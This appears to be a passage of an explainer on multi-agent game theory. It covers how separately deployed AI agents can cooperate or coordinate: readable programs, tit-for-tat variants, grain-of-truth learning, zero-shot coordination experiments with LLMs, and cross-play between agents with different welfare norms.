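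The program compares the two texts and never runs the other program. Two programs that each simulated the other might never finish. But a single extra space in one text makes both programs defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* cites later work on programs that cooperate if they can prove certain facts about the other's code, even if the two texts differ.

Readable code can enforce an agreement, but the principals still have to choose one. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, principal 1 might submit a program that plays B unless the other program matches a specific text, and principal 2 might do the same with S. Neither program matches the text the other requires, so the agents go to different concerts.

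To see whether language models can play such games, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tests how well they read strategic code. Each model was given 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 87.6 per cent of the original programs correctly, and 84.2 per cent after every name in the code had been replaced with a meaningless string. Programs that randomise were harder to classify. The test involves only one kind of partner, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing unconditional cooperation from **tit-for-tat**, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move.

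In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. The agents then saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten exchanges in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't earn much more than their opponents.

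The researchers also simulated evolution, in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, where players can take each other's coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

These results don't isolate the effect of readable code, because the programs could also react to past moves. They used the opponent's code most in the first exchange and much less after that. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and relied more on variants of tit-for-tat, which works just as well when the code is hidden.

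### Agents that are built alike

Two agents' choices may also be linked without either reading the other's code, for example if both companies use the same base model. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do.

Let s be the probability an agent assigns to its partner making the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth −s − 3(1 − s) = 2s − 3, and defecting is worth −2s. Cooperating is better if s is above 3/4.

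This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count, and the agent's choice has no effect on its partner's, so defecting is always better by 1. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they predict, and define new kinds of equilibrium that account for such similarities.

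Even if the agents reason evidentially, their principals may want to replace them. A principal that secretly replaced its agent with one that always defects would gain 1, because the other agent would still believe it was facing a copy of itself and would cooperate. Deploying two cooperating copies is therefore not a Nash equilibrium between the principals, unless they also treat their own choices as linked.

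### Hidden delegates

Economists have studied the same problem with human agents such as managers and lawyers, whose contracts a rival may not see. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if contracts are hidden and can give an agent any incentives its principal wants, delegation leaves the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only such outcome, so a hidden contract can't produce cooperation.

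The fishing game from earlier has two equilibrium outcomes, so a delegate could make more of a difference. Company 2 gets 4 if company 1 stays away. If company 1 comes, each gets 2 if the lake is shared and −1 if it is stripped. If company 2 can't recall its agent, company 1 may reasonably expect the agent to strip the lake, and so stay away, but it may just as reasonably expect the agent to share, and so come.

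Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai studied hidden delegation in 1997 using the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The second player would like to send a delegate with orders to refuse any offer below, say, half. If the proposer can't see these orders, it has no reason to raise its offer unless it already expects them.

A delegate can have commitment value if there is a chance that the other side will see it. In the fishing game, suppose company 1 sees company 2's agent with probability q before deciding, and otherwise relies on what it expects.

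- If company 1 expects a threat, a threatening agent earns company 2 a payoff of 4. A sharing agent earns 4 − 2q, because company 1 comes whenever it sees that the agent will share. The threat is better for any q above zero.
- If company 1 expects sharing, a threatening agent earns 4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1, and a sharing agent earns 2. The threat is better if q is above 0.6.

Above 0.6, company 2 therefore prefers the threatening agent whatever company 1 expects. Company 1 should then expect the threat and stay away, even when it sees nothing.

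A hidden delegate can also have commitment value if the other side knows which agents are available. If every model that company 2 could rent is known never to back down, company 1 doesn't need to see company 2's contract to know that its agent won't back down. Katz's result doesn't apply to this case, because company 2 can't freely choose its agent's incentives.

### What behaviour reveals

In a game with many steps, an agent can learn about its partner's policy from what the partner does, but only in situations that arise. Two grim triggers that can see each other's moves produce the same record as two agents that cooperate unconditionally, so an agent has to defect to find out whether its partner would punish a defection.

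Noise makes inference slower. Suppose an agent believes that its partner either always deviates from some agreed behaviour, with a prior probability of 10 per cent, or never does. A deviation shows up as a deviation with probability 0.9, and cooperation looks like a deviation with probability 0.1. Each sighting is therefore nine times as likely if the partner deviates, so it multiplies the odds by 9:

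| Sightings in a row | Odds that the partner always deviates | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 81 to 1 | about 99% |

A signal of cooperation divides the odds by 9, so one sighting followed by one such signal brings the probability back to 10 per cent.

An agent could punish its partner after two sightings of deviation in a row. But over 100 steps, a partner that always cooperates has about a 60 per cent chance of triggering this rule at least once. Requiring three sightings in a row reduces the chance to about 8 per cent, but also makes it easier for a dishonest partner to avoid punishment. A partner that deviates at every other step will usually trigger the stricter rule only when a false sighting falls between two correct ones.

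### Tit-for-tat in more complex games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone knows which move is cooperative, but in most games an agent has to work out what counts as cooperation and how serious a deviation is. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) do this with an algorithm they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

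They test it in the Coin Game. Two players of different colours move around a 5 × 5 board, and each gets 1 point for picking up any coin. If a player picks up a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest if each picks up only coins of their own colour.

Before deployment, the agent learns two pairs of policies in a simulator. The cooperative pair maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and in the selfish pair each player maximises its own. During play, the agent does the following:

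1. Estimate how much the partner gained by its latest action, compared with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen.
2. Add this gain to a running debit.
3. Play the cooperative policy as long as the debit doesn't exceed a threshold T.
4. If it does, calculate how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the debit. Play selfishly for that many steps, then clear the debit and cooperate again.

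Lerer and Peysakhovich used T = 1 and α = 4. With these settings in our Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that defects once gains 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold. A second defection raises the debit to 2, so the punishment has to reduce the partner's total payoff by more than 8. Each step of mutual defection gives the partner 1 less than mutual cooperation would, so the agent defects for nine steps if we ignore discounting. If α is infinite, the punishment never ends. A higher threshold prevents estimation errors from setting off punishments, but it also lets a careful partner cheat more.

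In a tournament, the researchers drew policies at random from 100 cooperative and 100 selfish training runs and ran 1,000 matches of 1,000 steps for each pairing. The table gives the average points that a cooperative partner and a selfish partner each earned against four kinds of agent.

| Partner | Against always cooperative | Against always selfish | Against approximate tit-for-tat | Against strict grim trigger |
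|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 69 | −56 | 66 | −56 |
| Selfish | 108 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

An agent scores more by being selfish when its partner always cooperates, but against a partner playing approximate tit-for-tat, it scores twice as much by cooperating. Two tit-for-tat agents scored 63 points each. Tit-for-tat doesn't fully protect the agent that uses it, which lost 14 points on average against a selfish partner, while a selfish agent in its place would have gained 2.

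The strict grim trigger became permanently selfish whenever its partner did anything that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have done. It ended up exploiting even cooperative partners, because each agent had learned its own approximation of the cooperative policy. In the Coin Game, for instance, a partner that took a different but equally good route to a coin would set off the punishment.

Approximate tit-for-tat requires the agent to observe the game's state and its partner's actions. For games where these are hidden, Peysakhovich and Lerer designed another algorithm, consequentialist conditional cooperation, which uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above a cutoff, set between the average it would expect with a cooperative partner and the average it would expect with a selfish one.

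In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating agent gets −1 per step from a cooperator and −3 from a defector, so the cutoff for punishment might be an average of −2. A partner that defected 40 per cent of the time would leave the agent with an average of −1.8 and escape punishment. If rewards are noisy, the agent also needs a long record to distinguish a selfish partner from bad luck.

### Testing whether a partner is learning to cooperate

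Another problem is that a partner's early mistakes while learning can look like defection. Agents can handle this with punishments of limited length if they can verify whether each other's actions come from an agreed learning algorithm. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, divide play into blocks. In each block, an agent learns and plays the policy that maximises a welfare function, or a punishment policy if the other agent deviated in the previous block. They prove that, under several technical conditions, this is a learning equilibrium and welfare converges to at least a local maximum.

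Usually an agent sees only its partner's actions, so it has to infer which algorithm produced them. Clifton and Riché designed **learning tit-for-tat** for this case. The agent trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a punishment policy on the negative of its partner's reward. At the end of each episode of 20 steps, it compares two explanations of the partner's recent actions:

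- The partner is learning to maximise the total reward, with some amount of random exploration that the agent estimates.
- The partner is following some other policy, which the agent approximates by fitting a neural network to the partner's actions.

The agent calculates how probable the recent actions are under each explanation. It then resamples these figures many times and counts how often the second explanation fits better. If this happens in more than a fraction q of the samples, the agent concludes that the partner isn't cooperating and punishes it for one episode. In practice, the agent averages the test over several episodes to make it more stable. An agent with q = 0.95 punishes only on strong evidence, while one with q = 0.55 needs very little.

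Clifton and Riché tested agents with q = 0.95 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, running each pairing ten times. Two such agents learned to cooperate and reached the highest total payoff. The researchers also built an exploiter that knows q, runs the same test on its own behaviour, and acts selfishly whenever it expects to avoid punishment. The exploiter eventually cooperated too, apparently because it came to expect punishment if it didn't. When paired with an ordinary selfish learner, the q = 0.95 agent kept punishing, and both did badly.

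Real principals probably wouldn't know each other's q, so the researchers also treated the choice of q as a game. The table shows part of the results for 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives the row agent's average reward per step, followed by the column agent's.

| | Learning tit-for-tat, q = 0.55 | Learning tit-for-tat, q = 0.95 | Exploiter that assumes q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
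| **Learning tit-for-tat, q = 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Learning tit-for-tat, q = 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

If the exploiter guesses q correctly, it gets −0.98, slightly more than the −1 from constant cooperation. Its victim gets −1.41. If the exploiter faces a stricter test than it expects, it gets −1.81. But two agents with strict tests do worse together than two with lenient tests.

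In the only equilibrium of the full table, the row principal deploys q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise. The column principal deploys learning tit-for-tat (q = 0.55) with probability 0.88 and the exploiter otherwise. The row principal benefits from being unpredictable. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the payoffs have standard errors of up to 0.1, and some of the payoff differences that determine the probabilities are smaller than that. All the pairings with learning tit-for-tat had settled on cooperation by the end of the 4,000 steps, so the exploiter's advantage was temporary.

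The test also depends on a good guess about how a cooperative partner would learn. A partner that cooperates but uses a very different learning method could fail the test. Clifton and Riché think their most restrictive assumption may be that each agent knows the other's rewards.

### Agents that learn to infer their partner's policy

A principal can train an agent in conditions where inferring its partner's policy increases its reward, instead of programming a test. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 steps. Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against fixed policies. The fixed policies cooperated with randomly drawn probabilities that depended only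 on both players' last moves. The agents were not told which kind of partner they were facing.

Under two training methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told each agent who its partner was, and also when the researchers removed the fixed policies from training. Hiding the partner's identity therefore helped produce cooperation here.

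Weis and colleagues explain this with a chain of effects that they tested separately. An agent trained only against random fixed policies adapts to its partner during an episode, which makes it vulnerable to **extortion**, in which the partner takes the larger share of the payoff but makes cooperation just attractive enough for the agent to continue. When they froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. With one of the training methods, the new agent earned about 1.25 per step, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

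The researchers then trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more within an episode, and further training strengthened this. In the original experiment, these steps happen at the same time, because the random partners keep the agents adaptive and the other learning agents exploit this. An agent that can already identify its partner doesn't need to adapt during the episode, so its partner has nothing to exploit and the pressure towards cooperation disappears.

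The result is limited to one game, small networks and moves that both players see without error. With one training method, some pairs of extortionate agents later returned to defecting. The learning agents also trained against each other, which separate principals can't arrange without cooperating. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent from one company's training run would cooperate with an agent from another's.

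### Can an agent's prior include the policy it meets?

Inference from behaviour can go badly wrong if the partner's true policy isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose the agent thinks its partner either always deviates or never does, but the partner actually deviates at a quarter of the steps. The agent will see a deviation about 30 per cent of the time, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. It will see cooperation more often, so after 100 steps it will be almost certain that its partner never deviates.

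A small prior probability is much less harmful than zero. If an agent starts with a probability of one in a million that its partner always deviates, seeing seven deviations in a row raises that probability above 80 per cent. If the probability starts at zero, no evidence can raise it.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in a repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the agents always choose the best response to their beliefs and every agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning it gives the others' actual policies a positive probability. The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because those policies are themselves best responses to the agents' priors. The set of policies that a prior covers therefore has to include policies that result from reasoning about that same set.

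Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until some fixed step, or until its partner defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior an agent has over these policies, its best response is also in the set. This stops being true if we add tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperating once its partner does, so an agent that has defected may do best to start cooperating again, which none of the original policies does.

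Finding a large set of policies that works is especially hard in games like the one between the guard and the intruder. If both players followed predictable rules and learned to predict each other perfectly, the guard would always choose the intruder's door and the intruder would always avoid the guard's, but both can't happen. John Nachbar proved more general versions of this result in 1997 and 2005. He showed that in such games, agents can't always learn to predict each other and respond almost optimally if their set of policies meets two natural conditions. One is that the set stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions. The other is roughly that, for every randomising policy, the set also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the original was reasonably likely to take.

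Leike and colleagues avoid this by giving up the second condition. Their policies are programs that can query a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also queries the oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle about which of two doors it is more likely to choose, then choose the other. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, and the program chooses each door half the time. The resulting set of policies includes every policy that an ordinary computer could follow, as well as best responses to priors over the set.

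Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. They also show that a grain of truth isn't enough for agents that don't know what game they are playing, because these agents may avoid the experiments they would need to learn. For example, an agent that thinks its partner might be playing grim trigger has a good reason not to test this by defecting. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough for play to approach an equilibrium.

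A computer can approximate a reflective oracle as closely as we like, but it can never determine how close it has come. Requiring all players to use the same oracle is a harder condition to meet. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. For separate principals, the oracle would be one more thing to agree on before deployment.

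Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies Kalai and Lehrer's approach to language models. Each agent guesses its opponent's policy, choosing more probable policies more often, and plans a good response to that guess. Kang proves that the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem assumes a grain of truth and excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. If an agent only predicts and responds to its opponent's next move, the theory guarantees only an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

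Kang tested these predictions in five repeated games and reports that the results agree with them. However, the only model tested was Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against copies of itself. A model is probably more likely to guess the policy of its own copy than that of another company's model, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the grain-of-truth assumption holds between separately developed agents.

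The agents in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) approach equilibrium without predicting a particular opponent. They belong to large populations, play many matches, and believe that their opponents' behaviour follows fixed probabilities. Once the populations reach a steady state, the overall distribution of behaviour really is constant. This steady state is closer to a Nash equilibrium when the agents are more patient and live longer. A shopping agent that deals with thousands of sellers might learn this way, but an agent that faces a single rival has no such population to learn from.

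## What happens when separately trained agents meet?

Researchers train agents in separate runs and then swap partners between runs to measure what principals lose by choosing policies independently. An agent plays with the partner from its own training run in **self-play** and with a partner from a different run in **cross-play**.

Suppose one training run for repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky settles on B and another settles on S. In self-play, the players from each run reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. But if player 1 from the run that chose B meets player 2 from the run that chose S, both earn nothing. A developer who tested only in self-play would not notice the problem.

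The gap between self-play and cross-play scores measures how much score is lost when the policies are chosen separately, but it can be misleading. If one agent is a weaker player, the stronger one scores lower with it than with its own partner, even when the two agree on what to do. The gap can also be small because the agents do equally badly in both tests.

### Coordinating with a stranger

Agents that share every reward can still fail in cross-play. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 as **zero-shot coordination**, in which agents from separate training runs have to work together at their first meeting, without retraining. Their designers may agree in advance on a general training rule, but not on policies for a particular game, because they don't yet know which game the agents will play.

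Hu and colleagues proposed **other-play**, a rule that keeps agents from relying on arbitrary choices. Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each gets a reward of 1, or 0.9 if it is the tenth lever. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Ordinary training will usually settle on one of the first nine levers, but two separate runs will settle on the same one only one time in nine.

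Under other-play, the agent trains with a partner whose labels the training program shuffles at random, in any way that leaves the game unchanged. Training then maximises the average of

V(π¹, φ(π²))

over all such relabellings φ, where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies. Any of the nine equal levers now earns only 1/9 on average. The tenth lever keeps its place under every relabelling, because no other lever pays 0.9, so it earns 0.9 every time. Separate runs therefore all choose the tenth lever.

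### The Cat and Dog game

Hayler and colleagues brought this kind of test to LLM agents. Their game with Alice, Bob and the light bulb is called Cat and Dog. Bob tries to guess which animal Alice sees, and they share all rewards. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong one −10, and declining to guess 0.5. Alice moves first. She can end the game for a reward of 1, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or signal by turning the light on or leaving it off. Signaling has no penalty, but removing the wall subtracts 5, so the pair ends up with 5 if Bob then guesses correctly.

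The light can carry the message perfectly, but there are two equally good codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog". If both players use the same code, they earn 10. If they use opposite codes, Bob always guesses wrong and they lose 10. When Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability p, and expects him to guess, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4. Two strangers have no reason to think p is higher than 1/2, where signalling is worth 0, so Alice should remove the wall. Other-play leads to the same answer, because swapping "on" and "off" leaves the game unchanged.

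Many of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on means cat", which worked when it played with a copy of itself. In one episode with GPT-5.2 as Bob, Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and then chose its usual one. GPT-5.2 decided that "on means dog" was the natural convention, by analogy with a warning light, and the pair lost 10.

Even two copies of a model don't always agree on what a signal means. Over 100 episodes with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5, mostly because it usually removed the wall. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical instance, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

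### Nine games for programs

Hayler and colleagues also asked five models to write programs for both roles in nine games. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The instructions told each model that its program would play with independently written ones and that it should aim for a high score with them. Each model wrote six pairs of programs per game. The cross-play score for models i and j averages the two ways of assigning roles:

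½ [V(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + V(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)].

The table gives averages over the five models. The last column shows cross-play scores after the researchers added a shared statement of coordination principles to the prompts.

| Game | Task | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | signal the animal or show it | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | ten rounds of a similar game | 96.3 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
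| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | the same, but the sender can't see which signal its button produces | 73.4 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | reveal a card through a move, with one best code | 9.48 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | the same, with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
| Narrow Tunnel | swap ends of a tunnel with room for one in the middle | −11.5 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
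| Matrix Game | choose a matching row and column in a large grid | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Permuted Levers | pull the same lever despite different numbering | 4.58 | 5.49 | 5.92 |

In Cat and Dog, programs earned almost the maximum when one model had written both halves together, but programs by different models did slightly worse than random guessing. Programs that the same model wrote in separate attempts could also fail to coordinate. Claude Opus 4.5's averaged −7.5 with one another, while GPT-5.2's averaged 9.54, though each average comes from only three pairings. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, programs in cross-play earned about half of the 50 points that the safe option guarantees over ten rounds.

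Two of the games don't show the expected gap. In Brittle Bridge, some models couldn't write a good pair of programs even for self-play. In Permuted Levers, the players learn after every round whether they matched, so two strangers can search for a common lever and then keep choosing it.

The near-perfect cross-play score in Tiny Hanabi Fixed comes from the names of the actions. The models matched letters to card numbers in alphabetical order, which selects one of two equally good codes. Other-play can't use names and would choose the safe option, worth 8. But in the original Tiny Hanabi, the best code doesn't follow alphabetical order. Some programs used the alphabetical code and others used the code with the best payoff, and the cross-play score dropped to 6.48.

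In Cat and Dog, too, many programs relied on an order, but not all used the same one. Alphabetically, "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on". Some programs treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, while others put "on" first. If the description were in German, the alphabetical order of the animals would reverse, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

### Reasoning and shared principles

Giving models more time to reason had mixed effects on the Cat and Dog game. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often concluded that its partner would share a convention. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.75 and 1.2, with no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74 per cent of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate of removing the wall rose from 26 to 49 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 6 to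 11 per cent, far below that of the older GPT-5.2. The small model Qwen3-14B usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

The shared statement had a much clearer effect in this game. It tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on a convention that has an equivalent alternative, or on roles the players could just as well swap. This is close to other-play expressed in words. In a later set of games with four models choosing each move, pairs of different models averaged 2.9 without the statement, and individual pairings ranged from −1 to 6. With the statement, every pairing scored exactly 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the individual scores without the statement are very uncertain.

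The statement achieves this by making agents give up signals, so programs for Cat and Dog scored 5.50 in self-play instead of 9.75. In longer games it can make agents too cautious. Two copies of GPT-5.2 earned 83 points in Ad-Hoc Conventions by developing a code as they played. With the statement, they took the safe option every round and earned 50. The table also shows lower cross-play scores in three games, and most of the improvements outside Cat and Dog are small compared with the standard errors.

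Developers must agree on the statement before using it. This is much less demanding than agreeing on policies, because the same text works for every game, but it still requires some contact between developers.

Some tests of separate models find no large gap. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In self-play, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these figures. Agents that learn Hanabi from scratch usually do much worse in cross-play than in self-play. Language models may show a smaller gap because they learn from much of the same human writing, so they start with some common conventions. Hayler and colleagues point out that the Hanabi study gives points for games that the usual rules would score as zero, and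 that its best agents still score well below experienced human players.

### Separate training with conflicting interests

In the games so far, both principals want the same outcome. Stastny and colleagues compared self-play and cross-play in four games where interests at least partly conflict. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, each player is tempted to exploit the other, but there is one obvious way to cooperate. Repeated Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky has no such temptation, since neither player gains from a mismatch, but coordinating is difficult because B and S are both reasonable choices.

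Their fourth game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, combines the two problems. A red and a blue player move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto a "cooperation" coin together to collect it, and one of them benefits more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement" coin. The total reward is highest if the players always collect cooperation coins. A rule that also values equality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin without punishment.

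The researchers trained two kinds of agent. One used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), a method that Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. At each update, player 1 changes its policy parameters θ₁ by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is ordinary learning, a small step that raises player 1's own value. The second term takes account of the other player's next step. Player 2 will follow the slope ∇₂V₂. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1 can alter that slope, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 gains from the resulting change in player 2's policy. LOLA has no explicit welfare function.

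The other kind of agent used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Its cooperative policy can maximise any welfare function the principal chooses, and its punishment policy minimises the partner's reward. Stastny and colleagues used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one,

V₁ + V₂ − β E|e₁ − e₂|,

where eᵢ is a running total of player i's rewards that gives recent ones more weight, and β sets the penalty for inequality. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always meeting at B gives the larger sum but makes the running totals diverge. With a large enough β, an inequity-averse agent prefers to meet at S.

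### The normalised score

Payoffs from different games are hard to compare, and scoring every outcome by a single welfare function would take sides in the disagreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore score a policy profile π by

max over w of [w(π) − w(πᵈ)] / [w* − w(πᵈ)],

where w runs over the welfare functions in the experiment, w* is the highest attainable value of w, and πᵈ is a profile in which cooperation fails. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always meeting at B scores 1 because it is the best outcome by the utilitarian function. Always meeting at S also scores 1, by the inequity-averse function, and always missing each other scores 0. An outcome gets a low score only if it is poor by both standards.

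In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated when paired with each other (cross-play). In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores were slightly below self-play scores when both agents had the same welfare function, and far below them when the agents had different ones.

LOLA agents had the same problem even though they were not given a welfare function. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, different runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, so agents from those runs failed to coordinate in cross-play. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all competent LOLA agents favoured equal payoffs, so labelling some of them "utilitarian" made little difference to their cross-play scores.

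The researchers chose the training settings that gave the best self-play results and discarded some failed runs. In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, they also removed utilitarian agents that had learned to meet at S. This selection may widen the gap between self-play and cross-play, but it doesn't explain why pairs with different welfare functions did so much worse than pairs with the same one.

Part of the loss follows from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose π and π′ are equilibria that maximise different welfare functions, and player 1 follows π while player 2 follows π′. Player 1 is then deviating from π′, so it can't get more than V₁(π′). Player 2 is deviating from π, so it can't get more than V₂(π). If player 1 insists on B and player 2 on S, player 1 therefore gets at most 2 per step and player 2 at most 1, which is what each would have had by accepting the other's choice. (Stastny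 and colleagues state a stronger limit, the lower of a player's values in the two equilibria, but the equilibrium conditions don't imply it.)

Punishment can make the failure permanent. Suppose each agent follows its own equilibrium until the other deviates, and then does whatever hurts the other most. Player 1 hurts player 2 most by always playing B, and player 2 hurts player 1 most by always playing S. Each agent sees the other's first move as a deviation, so they go to different concerts forever.

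### Agents with more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues' formal definition of a norm includes a rule pᵢ for judging from player i's history h whether someone has deviated. An agent complies with the norm if it follows one of the norm's normative policies whenever pᵢ(h) is false and one of its punishment policies whenever pᵢ(h) is true. Ordinary tit-for-tat changes its behaviour in response to its partner, but within a single norm.

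A **norm-adaptive policy** has at least two norms and a rule Nᵢ that selects one of them after each history. The rule must select each norm after at least one history. For example, an agent might play B at first and switch to S if its partner has played S three times in a row.

The rules for switching can also clash. If each agent adopts the other's norm after a miss, the one at B moves to S while the one at S moves to B, and they miss each other again. They can avoid this by each choosing B or S at random with equal probability after every miss. Each draw then has a one-half chance of producing a match, so they need two draws on average.

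In the researchers' norm-adaptive version of tit-for-tat, each agent has a set of welfare functions and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a welfare function from the set, either at random or by preference, and play its cooperative policy.
2. If the partner's actions fit a different welfare function in the set, draw a new function.
3. If the actions fit none of them and look like defection, punish the partner as before.

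Checking for disagreement before checking for defection matters because the original algorithm sometimes mistook disagreement for defection. In the asymmetric Coin Game, it punished partners for actions that served an impartial welfare function.

In Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents failed to coordinate only when their two sets had no function in common. When the sets overlapped, average payoffs were close to the best attainable. The results in the asymmetric Coin Game fit this pattern less closely. The table gives the normalised cross-play score for each pair of sets, with one player's set in the rows and the other's in the columns.

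| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the row player is utilitarian and the column player inequity-averse, making either of them flexible raises the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. With the roles reversed, agents with no function in common scored 0.92, probably because only the first arrangement leads to punishment. There, the disadvantaged column player takes disagreement coins, and its utilitarian partner treats this as defection. In the reversed arrangement, the inequity-averse row player is willing to let its partner take such coins, but the utilitarian partner doesn't take them.

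### Flexible agents can lose out

An agent that can follow either norm will end up following its partner's norm if the partner has only one. To see what this means for the principals, suppose each deploys an agent that either insists on its principal's favourite concert or is flexible. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S. Ignoring the few steps they need to find each other, the payoffs per step are:

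| | Principal 2's agent insists on S | Principal 2's agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1's agent insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Principal 1's agent is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

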